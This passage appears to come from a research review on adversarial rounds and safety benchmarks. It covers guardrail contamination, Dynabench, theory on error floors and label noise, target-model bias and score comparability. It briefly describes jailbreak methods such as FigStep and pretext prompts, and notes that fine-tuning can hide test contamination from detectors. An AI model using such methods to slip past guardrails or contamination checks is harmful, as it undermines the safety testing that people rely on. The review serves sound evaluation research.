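LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap disappears, as it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts, whether old or new. Young suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for new attacks because its gap was the smallest, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each group.

For the three strongest guardrails, the gap is far larger than picking the luckiest of 100 versions could produce, and it also exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points for a set of 145 prompts.

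These guardrails may not have memorised the public prompts, because the new prompts were also subtler and some of their labels are open to dispute. Many of the public prompts openly ask for something harmful, such as a program that hijacks computers, while the new ones mostly hide their purpose behind a professional pretext. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Another, also labelled an attack, asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many competent people would consider an acceptable question.

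Among the public prompts, the guardrails' average error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a well-known test, but was 57% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Evidently, publication alone doesn't make prompts easy. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that the gap could come from a difference in the kind of prompt.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap. A detector called protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unseen items from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have been tested on a task it wasn't trained for. JailbreakBench's harmful items are mostly plain requests, without the tricks that detectors of prompt injections or jailbreaks are trained to recognise. An F1 of zero means that the detector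 correctly flagged none of the harmful items, which is more typical of a mismatch between tasks than of memorisation.

### Altered versions of public items

Altering an existing item should give a cleaner comparison than writing a new one, since the subject and the harm stay the same. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used AI tools to change the text and images in two public safety tests for models that accept pictures, then ran 17 models on the original and altered versions. On VLSBench, the share of safe responses fell by 0.4 to 8.2 points. On MLLMGuard, the share of responses that were both safe and responsible fell by 2.8 to 17.6 points. GPT-4o's share fell from 40.4% to 24.7%.

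Wang and colleagues conclude that models may have memorised safe and unsafe answers without understanding the danger. However, they chose the two edits for this experiment because they had done the most damage in earlier trials. One was FigStep, a known jailbreak that moves a written request into an image. The altered items were therefore harder as well as newer.

Their results for separate edits are more useful. The table gives them for one model, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, which scored 40.2% on the original MLLMGuard items.

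| Edit | Drop, in points |
|---|---|
| FigStep | 23.1 |
| Rephrase the sentence | 14.1 |
| Replace up to five words | 13.3 |
| Add "answer step by step" | 9.2 |
| Mix several languages | 7.2 |
| Pad, flip or recolour the image | 3.7 |

Rephrasing is the edit that best isolates memorisation, because it should change the wording without making the request more deceptive. It lowered the model's score by 14 points. But adding "answer step by step" lowered the score by 9 points, even though it left the original question intact and memorisation should still have helped. At least some of the drop after rephrasing may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. The difference of about 5 points is a rough guess at how much familiarity with the wording raised this one model's score, and it assumes the rephrased requests were as hard as the originals.

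The edits in the main experiment also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 1.2 to 7 points. This could mean the models had memorised those tests, but it could equally mean they are easily distracted.

### Telling memory from difficulty

A more direct way to check for memorisation is to ask a model for something it could know only from having seen the item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) does this with questions on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to reconstruct missing parts of test items that could not be inferred from the rest of the item. They succeeded far less often with newly generated items than with existing benchmark items. The paper suggests that some of the remaining successes may have come from a pattern in the new items that made the next answer option guessable,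 which is a small-scale form of overfitting to style.

This is good evidence that new items stop current models from relying on memorisation, but it concerns ability rather than safety, and a program wrote the items. It also doesn't measure how many points memorisation had added to the models' scores.

Detecting contamination from the outside is less reliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that further reinforcement learning helps hide the evidence in models deliberately trained on test items. Several detectors scored close to 50%, the level of guessing, although one that uses a reference for comparison still scored about 88%. A developer's clean result on such a check is therefore a poor substitute for new items.

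No published study appears to isolate how much overfitting a round of human adversarial writing removes. The emoji rounds on Dynabench come close, because a model that did well on the older text rounds did badly on them. But the new messages were of a different kind, and annotators had written many of them to fool that model.

A fair test would need new people to write a second set to the same brief as the first, without a live model to attack. It would also need a model that predates both sets. Suppose this older model scores 80% on the published set and 70% on the new one. The new set is then about 10 points harder. If a recent model scores 95% and 70%, its gap is 25 points, and roughly 15 of them come from exposure to the published set or its style. The estimate would be rough, because a set that is 10 points harder for a weak model may not be 10 points harder for a strong one. But it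 would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of exposure, which the existing safety studies do not.

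## Do models keep improving as rounds are added?

In the safety rounds, retraining usually helped a lot at first and much less later. On Dynabench, the fourth hate speech classifier was barely better than the third on new attacks, and the last two emoji rounds brought no gain. But the hate speech rounds had no control group, and the 2019 dialogue study had one but ran only a few rounds. Two experiments from 2021 give a better idea of what adversarial rounds add to a model's training, although neither is about safety. A theory published in 2022 offers a reason why progress can stop.

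### One round with random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had 741 crowd workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question had to be a phrase in the passage. Workers were randomly assigned to try to fool a BERT model, to try to fool an ELECTRA model, or to a control group with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay, but workers with a model to fool also got a bonus for each question it answered wrongly. Because of the random assignment, differences between the resulting datasets must come from the live model and its bonus, not from who was in each group.

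Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. For example, if three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, one set got those three, a second got any three by the same group, and a third got any three by the control group. This separates the effect of fooling the model from the effect of merely trying to.

The table shows the results for RoBERTa, which neither group had attacked. The scores are the percentage of questions it answered in exactly the right words, averaged here over the published results for each test set. The three adversarial test sets come from an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool various models. The other twelve sets cover material such as news, trivia and biomedical articles.

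| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 23,100 existing questions | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| 11,330 that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 11,330 by people trying to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| 11,330 by the control group | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Existing, plus those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Existing, plus those by people trying to fool BERT | 37.0 | 47.0 |
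| Existing, plus those by the control group | 28.7 | 47.7 |

RoBERTa scored about nine points higher on the adversarial tests when trained on adversarial questions than when trained on the control questions, but it scored lower on the other twelve test sets. The questions that had fooled BERT lowered those scores the most. Adding them to the existing data reduced the average on the twelve sets from 46.6 to 42.2, even though the model had 50% more training questions.

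One of the twelve sets, DROP, is itself adversarial, and adversarial training helped on it. Without DROP, the deficit from training on questions by people trying to fool BERT, compared with control questions, doubles from 1.3 points to 2.6. RoBERTa was also a favourable case for adversarial training. When BERT and ELECTRA trained only on the questions that had fooled BERT, they did no better on average on the adversarial tests than when they trained on the control questions, and six to ten points worse on the twelve other sets.

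The likely reason is that successful attacks cover the task unevenly. Each group's development set had 1,130 questions. In the control set, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the set written by people trying to fool BERT and 50 in the set of questions that succeeded. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who saw its answers moved on to other questions. A model trained on the successful questions therefore has few date questions to learn from.

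Writers' mistakes may also have contributed, since some of the "successful" questions probably had the wrong answer marked as correct. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although Kaushik and colleagues discarded all the work of anyone who made too many mistakes.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round may teach a model only a few odd cases, while many rounds could together cover most of the task. To test this, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in about 20 days for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They made this feasible by using only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as the physics of sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

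The task was a simpler version of the one in *Adversarial NLI*, in which a model decides whether a passage definitely supports a statement. Three separate groups of workers wrote the statements. One group worked without a model, one worked with a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and one worked with a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group submitted 11,000 statements, 550 per round. At least three other people labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers discarded statements that the labellers could not agree on.

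For the final test, the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages, without a model to fool. They dropped 21 of these as too unclear, based on crowd workers' labels.

During the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. After that the adversarial statements pulled ahead. By round 20, a model trained on the statements from the updated condition was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The fixed-model condition finished between the two, and the differences among all three were statistically significant. The winning condition also had the least data left after checking:

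| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of ALBERT on the final test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The third row measures how often the wording of a statement gives away its label. The adversarial statements had fewer such clues, but a model could still label about 70% of them correctly without seeing the passage. The last row shows that the data also helped ALBERT, a model that was not used to collect it. However, the updated condition improved ALBERT by only 2.7 points over the ordinary statements, about half of RoBERTa's gain. Some of the adversarial data's value was evidently specific to the type of model that the workers had attacked.

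Even under these favourable conditions, scores on the held-back items were beginning to level off by round 20, so Wallace and colleagues stopped there. The best RoBERTa model was still almost nine points behind the crowd workers, who were right 93.2% of the time, although it had trained on about 700 statements for each passage.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Wallace and colleagues suggest that their result is more favourable than that of Kaushik and colleagues because they ran more rounds. Their early results support this, because the ordinary statements were still ahead after four rounds, and stopping there would have produced a result like Kaushik and colleagues'.

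But more rounds with improving models cannot be the whole explanation. The fixed-model condition also finished ahead of the ordinary one, even though its writers attacked the same model throughout, which made it in effect one very long round. How thoroughly the writers covered the material may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, compared with nearly 700 statements in the other experiment. When people write hundreds of statements about one passage, their odd cases are more likely to cover it fully when taken together.

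The tests also differed: Wallace and colleagues used new statements about familiar passages, whereas Kaushik and colleagues used twelve datasets from elsewhere. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, none of the three conditions clearly improved on the starting model. Both sets of experiments therefore indicate that adversarial training helps with the material the attacks cover, but there is little sign that it helps more generally. The hate speech classifiers followed the same pattern, with large gains on the Dynabench messages and small ones on other datasets.

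The 20-round result applies only partly to safety because it covered ten known passages, while a hate speech classifier has to deal with anything people might post. The Dynabench rounds on hate speech ended after seven. Reaching the same coverage would take far more writing, and nobody has shown that models would improve in the same way at that scale.

### Why three models can be enough

Shirali and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They describe the rounds as a loop:

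1. Developers fit a model to the current data.
2. Annotators collect inputs that this model gets wrong.
3. Organisers mix these errors with the original data and all the earlier errors, giving each batch equal weight.
4. Developers fit a new model to the mixture, and the loop repeats.

The second model trains on half original data and half inputs that the first model got wrong. The third trains on equal parts original data, errors by the first model, and errors by the second. At the end, all the models vote on each input and the majority decides. The goal is to make as few errors as possible across the full range of inputs that the organisers care about, which stays fixed.

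In the simplest case, every model fits its training mixture perfectly, so it can err only on inputs that the mixture lacks. For example, the first model might miss misspelt slurs. Annotators find all of these misses, and the second model, trained on them, gets them right but misses sarcasm. The third model is trained on both kinds of error and gets both right, though it may miss hateful emoji. No message fools two of the three models, so their majority vote is always right.

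Real models make some mistakes even on the kind of data that they trained on. Let ε be the largest share of its training mixture that a model gets wrong, and suppose that the original data match the target. Now two models can err on the same input, but only rarely:

- The first model errs on at most ε of the target.
- The second errs on at most ε of a half-and-half mixture, and so on at most 2ε of either half. The share of the target that both it and the first model get wrong is at most 2ε × ε = 2ε².
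- The third errs on at most 3ε of any of its three batches. It shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first model and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

The vote can be wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If ε is 1%, the error rate after three rounds is at most 0.11%.

The guarantee is more impressive when the original data do not match the target. If d is the largest possible difference between how often two models disagree on the original data and on the target, the limit for the vote becomes 11ε² + 8εd. With ε at 1% and d at 10%, a single model could be wrong on up to 11% of the target, but the vote of three would be wrong on at most 0.91%. This is the theory's best argument for adversarial rounds because it shows how they can make up for a poor initial dataset, provided the annotators find the kinds of input that the dataset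 lacked.

The theory's guarantee also applies to a vote among the models from successive rounds, and there is no comparable guarantee for the newest model alone. Organisers don't normally have the models vote. In both the dialogue and the hate speech studies, the researchers reported how each retrained model did by itself.

### How an error can survive every round

Further rounds may not lower the error much. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the vote's error rate never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the organisers weight the data and the votes.

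A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. There are 800 equally common inputs, and the models have an ε of 10%. Every model gets one hard input wrong. Each of the first 20 models also misses 19 other inputs, a different 19 for each model. When annotators collect one model's 20 errors, the hard input is only 5% of that batch. Later models can miss it in every batch and stay within their 10% allowance, so the process doesn't force them to learn it.

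From the 21st model on, each new model can also stay within the allowance by repeating all the mistakes of an earlier one, because that model's errors are now a small part of a large mixture. This is a form of forgetting. The vote stays wrong on the hard input forever, and one input in 800 is 0.125%, or exactly ε²/8.

This is a worst case, and a luckier series of models could reach zero error. Shirali and colleagues call three rounds optimal because both limits depend on ε², but 11ε² is 88 times as large as ε²/8. The theory therefore allows a large improvement after the third round, though it doesn't guarantee one.

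A more complicated design has a lower theoretical limit on error. Organisers first run three rounds and combine the three resulting models by majority vote. Annotators then attack this combined model instead of a single one, and the organisers add its errors to the original data and run another three rounds. After a third set of three rounds, a majority vote among the three combined models gives the final prediction. If the original data match the target, the final error rate is at most 543ε³, and in some cases it cannot fall below ε³/2.

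For small ε, ε³ is much smaller than ε², but 543 is a large number. The table compares the guarantees at different values of ε:

| Error of each model on its training mixture (ε) | Most error after three rounds (11ε²) | Floor in the worst cases (ε²/8) | Most error with the nested design (543ε³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 0.031% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.001% | 0.054% |

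At 10%, neither design guarantees an improvement over a single model. The nested design has a better guarantee than three ordinary rounds only when ε is below about 2%. These limits are cautious, and either design may do much better in practice. But the nested design needs nine models built in strict order, which is a lot of organisation for an uncertain gain, and Shirali and colleagues warn that adding further levels may be impractical.

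### Does progress stall in practice?

To test whether bad cases occur in practice as well as in a proof, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop without human writers, using two existing datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and SNLI (inference questions). They first trained a model on each dataset and kept only the items it labelled correctly, which ensured that a model of that type could in principle get everything right. They then trained a series of new models, each time giving more weight to items that earlier models had got wrong.

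They repeated this 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for SNLI. The vote's average error stayed above zero on both datasets, even after 20 or more rounds. On CIFAR-10, runs that started well tended to stay ahead of those that started badly.

The bad runs also resembled the case in the proof. Shirali and colleagues measured to what extent the vote also made the mistakes that pairs of early models shared, as it does on the hard input in the example. This measure predicted the final error moderately well (the correlation was 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 0.68 for SNLI). The vote's error rate at the same early stage predicted it poorly.

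These simulations are suggestive, but they used very small models, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters. The original models got only 73% and 68% of their training items right, and a modern language model might well do better. The simulations also had no way to invent new kinds of input, which is the main thing human annotators contribute.

Some recent automated work shows less sign of forgetting. In *RvB* (2026), one AI team attacks a guardrail and another repairs it. Over four rounds, the share of attacks that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and false alarms stayed low. Later versions also did better against attacks from earlier rounds. Four rounds are too few to test the theory's claim about the long run.

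A falling attack success rate can also make a model look safer than it is if the attackers have stopped improving. In automated experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), models became extremely resistant to an attack of fixed strength after several rounds of training, so the researchers had to strengthen the attack each round to keep finding failures. Researchers can't adjust the strength of human writers' attacks this way, so when the writers stop succeeding, it is hard to know whether the model has become robust or the writers have run out of ideas.

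### When the errors are mostly noise

In the cases discussed so far, every input has had a clear right answer. Continued improvement is less likely when labels are noisy, because a model cannot learn to predict random labels, and its apparent errors on those items will recur.

Suppose that 5% of the inputs have random labels and that the model errs on 1% of the rest. With two possible labels, any model will disagree with a random one half the time. For every 10,000 inputs:

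- 500 have random labels, and the model appears to be wrong on 250 of them.
- 9,500 have correct labels, and the model is wrong on 95 of them.

Annotators who find all of these apparent errors will collect 345 items, of which 250, or about 72%, are noise, even though only one input in 20 was noisy to begin with. Half of the next training mixture is original data, so about 39% of the mixture is noise. If the next model errs at the same rates, that share will reach about half after another round.

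Better models make this worse, because real errors become rarer while the noise stays the same:

| Model's error rate on correctly labelled inputs | Share of collected errors that are noise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of random labels exceeds ε, noise will make up a substantial part of the training mixture for a number of rounds that grows with the ratio of that share to ε. A model trained on such a mixture can lose accuracy on the clear cases because training pushes it so hard to fit labels that have no pattern.

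The theory does not include validation, which should remove some of the noise. How much it removes depends on where the noise comes from. Validators can easily catch a writer's slip. But if inputs are so ambiguous that the validators' labels are coin flips too, some will get through by chance. Under the tie-break rule from *Adversarial NLI*, half of these inputs would survive, and noise would still make up 57% of the confirmed errors in the example. Wallace and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires three out of three or four out of five people to agree, would cut this to about 37%. Few real inputs are this ambiguous, so these figures are pessimistic, but they show that a majority vote is a weak filter for inputs on which people truly disagree.

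A starting noise level of 5% is not especially high, judging by the review of invalid test questions that Stanford HAI cites. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, were broken.

An earlier OpenAI audit found the same concentration of faults that the theory predicts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, using other programs to check the fixes. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The test set was static and nobody had written its tasks to fool a model, but selecting the tasks that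 strong models got wrong had a similar effect, leaving a set with many faulty tasks.

### What the theory leaves out

Shirali and colleagues assume that annotators return a representative sample of the model's errors. Real annotators find some kinds of error and overlook others, as the shortage of "when" questions in the randomised experiment shows. The assumption strengthens the theory's finding that progress can stall, since this can happen even with perfect annotators. But it weakens the positive result for three rounds, because an error that nobody finds never enters the next mixture.

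The theory also assumes that ε and the target stay fixed, but in practice both soon change. Organisers often replace the model being attacked with a stronger one, as Nie and colleagues did when they switched from BERT to RoBERTa, and a stronger model can get below the error floor that limited its predecessor. The target changes when people find new ways to express hate, such as emoji. The theory is therefore a better argument against repeating the same kind of round in the hope of eliminating every error. It gives no reason to skip a round that covers something new, as the first emoji round did.

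The theory is about whether rounds produce better models, not whether they produce valid scores. A round that adds nothing to a model's training may still reveal how it fails, which is often all a safety test needs to do. The result on label noise matters most for testing. If organisers in the example made a test set from all 345 apparent errors, even a model that classified every clear input correctly would be expected to score only about 64%, because it could do no better than chance on the 250 items with random labels. It would score even lower if it tended to give the same answers on those items as the original target model, since the test would count all those answers as wrong.

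## Can scores from different rounds be compared?

Kiela and colleagues, who created Dynabench, hoped to use error rates to measure progress. They expected people to fool stronger models less often, which would make the rate "a concrete metric" of how well AI systems cope with human attackers. Rates can be compared when the same people attack several models under the same rules. But organisers usually change the model, the instructions and the source material all at once between rounds, and the annotators gain practice or leave.

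### Why a falling error rate is ambiguous

Suppose one model's error rate is 40% in round 1 and its successor's is 30% in round 2. The successor may be better, the second group of annotators may have been less skilled, or the organisers may have asked for a kind of attack that seldom works. Changes in the model and the attackers can also cancel out, so an unchanged error rate may mean that a better model faced better attackers.

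In the 2019 dialogue study, workers had to fool the original classifier, A0, in every round, which helps to separate changes in the workers' messages from changes in the classifiers. A0 missed more of the messages in round 3 than in round 1, so the newer classifiers must have improved by more than the workers' falling success rate suggests.

Scores from the hate speech rounds are harder to interpret. Kiela and colleagues take the target models' lower scores on later rounds as a sign that the messages became more adversarial. But M1, which was trained on none of the rounds and was not the target in round 2 or round 3, scored higher on round 3 than on round 2.

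A newer model isn't always better. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive generations of open chat models on unchanged trustworthiness tests. Scores moved by 8 points on average from one generation to the next, and nearly half of the 40 changes were for the worse.

### How the choice of target biases a test

Target-model bias occurs when organisers select items because one model failed them, which makes the items harder for that model and related models than for others. The extreme case is the dialogue study, where the design guaranteed scores of zero, but the bias can also reverse the ranking of models that were never targets.

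Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, label the same 1,000 messages. B is a slightly improved version of A and makes mostly the same mistakes, while C is a different type of model. The organisers then build a test from the 100 messages that A got wrong.

| Classifier | Errors on all 1,000 messages | Errors on the 100 that A got wrong | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
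| B | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| C | 150 | 20 | 80% |

C is the worst of the three on the full set of messages but easily the best on the new test, because most of its errors are on messages that A got right, and the test contains none of those.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this bias with 18 language models. Collecting human attacks on so many models would have been very expensive, so for the main experiment they used a program to filter four existing test sets, two on inference and two on common-sense questions. The filtering had three steps:

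1. They trained one of the 18 models on a small part of the task's training data.
2. Using that model's internal representation of each item, they trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data.
3. They removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until there was little left to remove.

They did this with each of the 18 models in turn and scored fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered test.

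Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for nearly all the models tested. On MNLI, one of the inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Random guessing would give about 33%.

The order of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. Some of this must be noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. On the common-sense sets, where most scores stayed well above guessing, strong models still tended to beat weak ones. But noise would push models up as often as down, and that isn't what happened when a model faced a test that its own pretrained version had filtered. Nearly every model then fell several places, and none rose. (The weakest had no room to fall.)

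The two inference sets also include five annotators' labels for each item. Stronger filtering models left more items on which the annotators disagreed, so differences between models' scores increasingly depended on disputed labels. Using several filtering models at once might reduce the bias, but Phang and colleagues do not expect it to solve this problem, which appeared with every filtering model.

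They also ran smaller tests on two sets that people had written against live models, *Adversarial NLI* and a question-answering set called AdversarialQA. All the models had trained only on ordinary data. On round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*, about half of them did no better than guessing. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat guessing, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. Annotators had written both rounds against RoBERTa-Large, but the copy tested here had different training data, so the bias evidently extends to models closely related to the target.

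This evidence is much more limited than the filtering results, since only two of the targets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models. It is also more favourable to human-written rounds. The items were harder for every model, but stronger models still generally did better. However, the strongest models in the filtering experiment distorted the rankings most, and neither target was among them.

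### The case against adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial test sets in general, mainly because collecting a model's failures guarantees low scores but does not ensure that the test measures the right ability. For instance, if a strong hate speech classifier catches every plain threat, a test made of its errors will contain no plain threats, and a new model that cannot recognise them will lose no points.

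They also worry that developers will have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better." A model can climb the ranking by making fewer errors than the target or simply by making different ones, as C does in the example above. They suggest that a developer could produce such a model deliberately by avoiding the data on which the target was pretrained.

Instead, they propose four criteria for a good test:

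1. A good score should be strong evidence that a model is good at the task, so the items must cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

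Adversarial rounds do best on the third criterion, statistical power. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, although both improvements remove a twentieth of the errors. Hard test sets therefore need far fewer annotated items, provided that their labels are correct, which depends on validation. For the fourth criterion, Bowman and Dahl recommend separate bias tests in addition to the main test. One such test compared results on HateCheck sentences across target groups and found that two models were weak at detecting hate against women.

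Adversarial rounds fall short on the first criterion. This matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether people can still break a model, but the objection fully applies when someone uses the results to rank models or identify a trend.

### What the Dynabench team answered

Kiela and colleagues addressed similar concerns in their 2021 paper, though not in reply to Bowman and Dahl. They write that the changing benchmark is probably the main obstacle to adoption, but compare it to machine translation, where researchers already accept that a score on the 2016 test from WMT, a yearly contest, isn't comparable with a score on the 2014 test.

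This means accepting that scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The analogy is reassuring only to people who want to know which system is best this year, because all of a year's entrants translate the same text. It also leaves out target-model bias, since WMT's organisers don't select sentences on the basis that one entrant mistranslated them.

Their second suggestion is to score each model on all the rounds so far, and on any good static test set, possibly giving recent rounds more weight. This would show whether a model had become worse at handling old attacks. But they give no rule for setting the weights, and different weights can change which model scores higher. On the hate speech test sets, M2 beats M1 by 13 points if all four rounds count equally and by 6 if the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If only the last two rounds count, M1 beats M2 by nearly 2 points. Averaging doesn't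 remove the bias either, because each model's average may include a round that people wrote against it.

Third, they recommend attacking several models with different architectures at once, as they had begun to do with two models in the fourth inference round. An item that fools both is less likely to reflect one model's quirk. They admit that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. They think a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in, but offer no guarantee. They also note that results on *Adversarial NLI* did not differ dramatically between models, and infer that dependence on the target model was not yet a big problem. But RoBERTa's below-chance scores suggest that it was already a problem for at least one family of models.

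### Rerunning the old model

The most useful of their proposals may be to have developers upload their models, so that the platform can automatically score old models on new items. Suppose that annotators attack model A in round 1 and its successor, model B, in round 2, and that the organisers then run A on the round 2 items:

| Model | Error rate on round 1 items, written against A | Error rate on round 2 items, written against B |
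|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 28% |
| B | Not tested | 30% |

A errs on 40% of the old items but only 28% of the new ones, so the new items are 12 points easier for A. The fall from A's 40% on the old items to B's 30% on the new ones is therefore no evidence that B improved on A. Without the rerun of A on the new items, the fall would seem to have happened because B is better.

We also can't conclude that B is worse. With 1,000 items in the round, a difference of 2 points is about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent, so it could easily be chance. More importantly, the annotators could see B's answers and write more items of the kind that fooled it. B could be considerably better than A and still make slightly more errors on items written to fool B.

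A's lower error rate also doesn't prove that the attacks became easier in general. Some of the 12-point drop comes from A no longer being the target. To estimate how much, the organisers need a third model, C, that was never a target and isn't closely related to A or B. Suppose C errs on 35% of the round 1 items and 33% of the round 2 items. The new items are then about 2 points easier in general, and roughly 10 points of A's drop come from it no longer being the target.

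B's penalty in round 2 is unknown. If it was also 10 points, B would have erred on about 20% of the items without it, 8 points fewer than A. If it was zero, B is 2 points worse than A. So the organisers can reject the claimed 10-point improvement, but they can't say with confidence which model is better. Running B on the round 1 items would help only if B had not been trained on data from that round, and successor models usually are trained on data from earlier rounds.

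The better solution is for the organisers to randomly assign some annotators in round 2 to attack A again while the others attack B. Suppose the error rates are 45% for A and 30% for B. Comparable people attacked both models live with the same instructions, so B is more robust to these attackers by 15 points. A had not changed, so the increase in its error rate from 40% to 45% shows that the attackers, the instructions or the materials had become harder on it. The disadvantage is that fewer people are looking for B's weaknesses.

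Bowman and Dahl similarly think that periodic adversarial competitions could usefully supplement an ordinary benchmark by comparing how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Gray Swan's agent contests come close to this, because participants attacked many models in the same period under the same rules.

All of this requires access to the old model. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, but a company may withdraw a commercial one. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers who revise a test run the same systems on the old and new versions, with matched tasks if possible. If they can't, it advises treating the versions as separate comparisons. For safety scores, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) treats a raw score as specific to a named set of scenarios and a configuration, and bases claims about deployment partly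 on differences between systems under matched conditions.

### Anchor items, ordinary messages and excluded targets

If the old model is gone, organisers can instead reuse some items from one round to the next. School examiners do this with anchor items, a set of questions that appears in every edition of an exam. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest of the exam, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced.

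*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applies the idea to Hugging Face's public leaderboard for language models, whose second version replaced most of the tests in the first. The paper notes that overall scores from the two versions can't be compared, but that part of one test, BIG-Bench, appears in both and could link them. For safety tests with rotating items, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable anchors with new hidden items, and keeping the rules for generating items and setting their difficulty.

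Anchors can age like any other static test set. Suppose a new model gains 10 points on the anchors only because it saw them in training. The organisers will think the model has improved by 10 points. If it scores the same on the new round as its predecessor did on the last one, they will wrongly conclude that the new items are 10 points harder. The anchors therefore have to stay secret, which is difficult when organisers must send them to a company's servers to test its model. Anchors from an earlier adversarial round also carry the bias of that round's target.

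A parallel sample of ordinary messages avoids that bias. The organisers ask similar people to write on the same subjects without trying to fool a model, as the control group did in the dialogue study, and then run the old and new models on these messages. If B makes fewer errors than A, it is better at the ordinary task, whatever happened in the adversarial rounds. But the sample can't show how either model responds to a determined attacker, and it may soon be so easy for strong models that their scores barely differ.

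Organisers can also leave the target out of the ranking, which takes no extra work and removes the most obvious unfairness. Phang and colleagues similarly advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to use the target to measure how difficult an adversarial test is. But B, in the earlier table of three classifiers, would still be at a disadvantage because it inherits most of A's errors. Excluding the target also removes the model that readers probably care about most, since organisers usually target the strongest model they can get.

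### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A more ambitious solution is to estimate every item's difficulty and every model's ability from the same data. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, does this. In the version that most recent studies of safety tests use, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 1.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 82% chance, and a model one unit below it has an 18% chance.

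The method gives a model more credit for passing hard items than a simple percentage does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ability estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different items. Comparing rounds requires such a scale, but something has to connect the rounds. The formula depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so raising every θ and b in round 2 by one unit would leave the predicted results unchanged. Two rounds with no models or items in common therefore have no common scale, whatever statistical method is used.

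Running the same models on different rounds links the scores, much as having the same pupils sit several versions of an exam links the versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes this method for a large benchmark analysed in separate parts. Every model answers the items in every part, and the researchers adjust each part's scale until the models' overall performance matches across parts.

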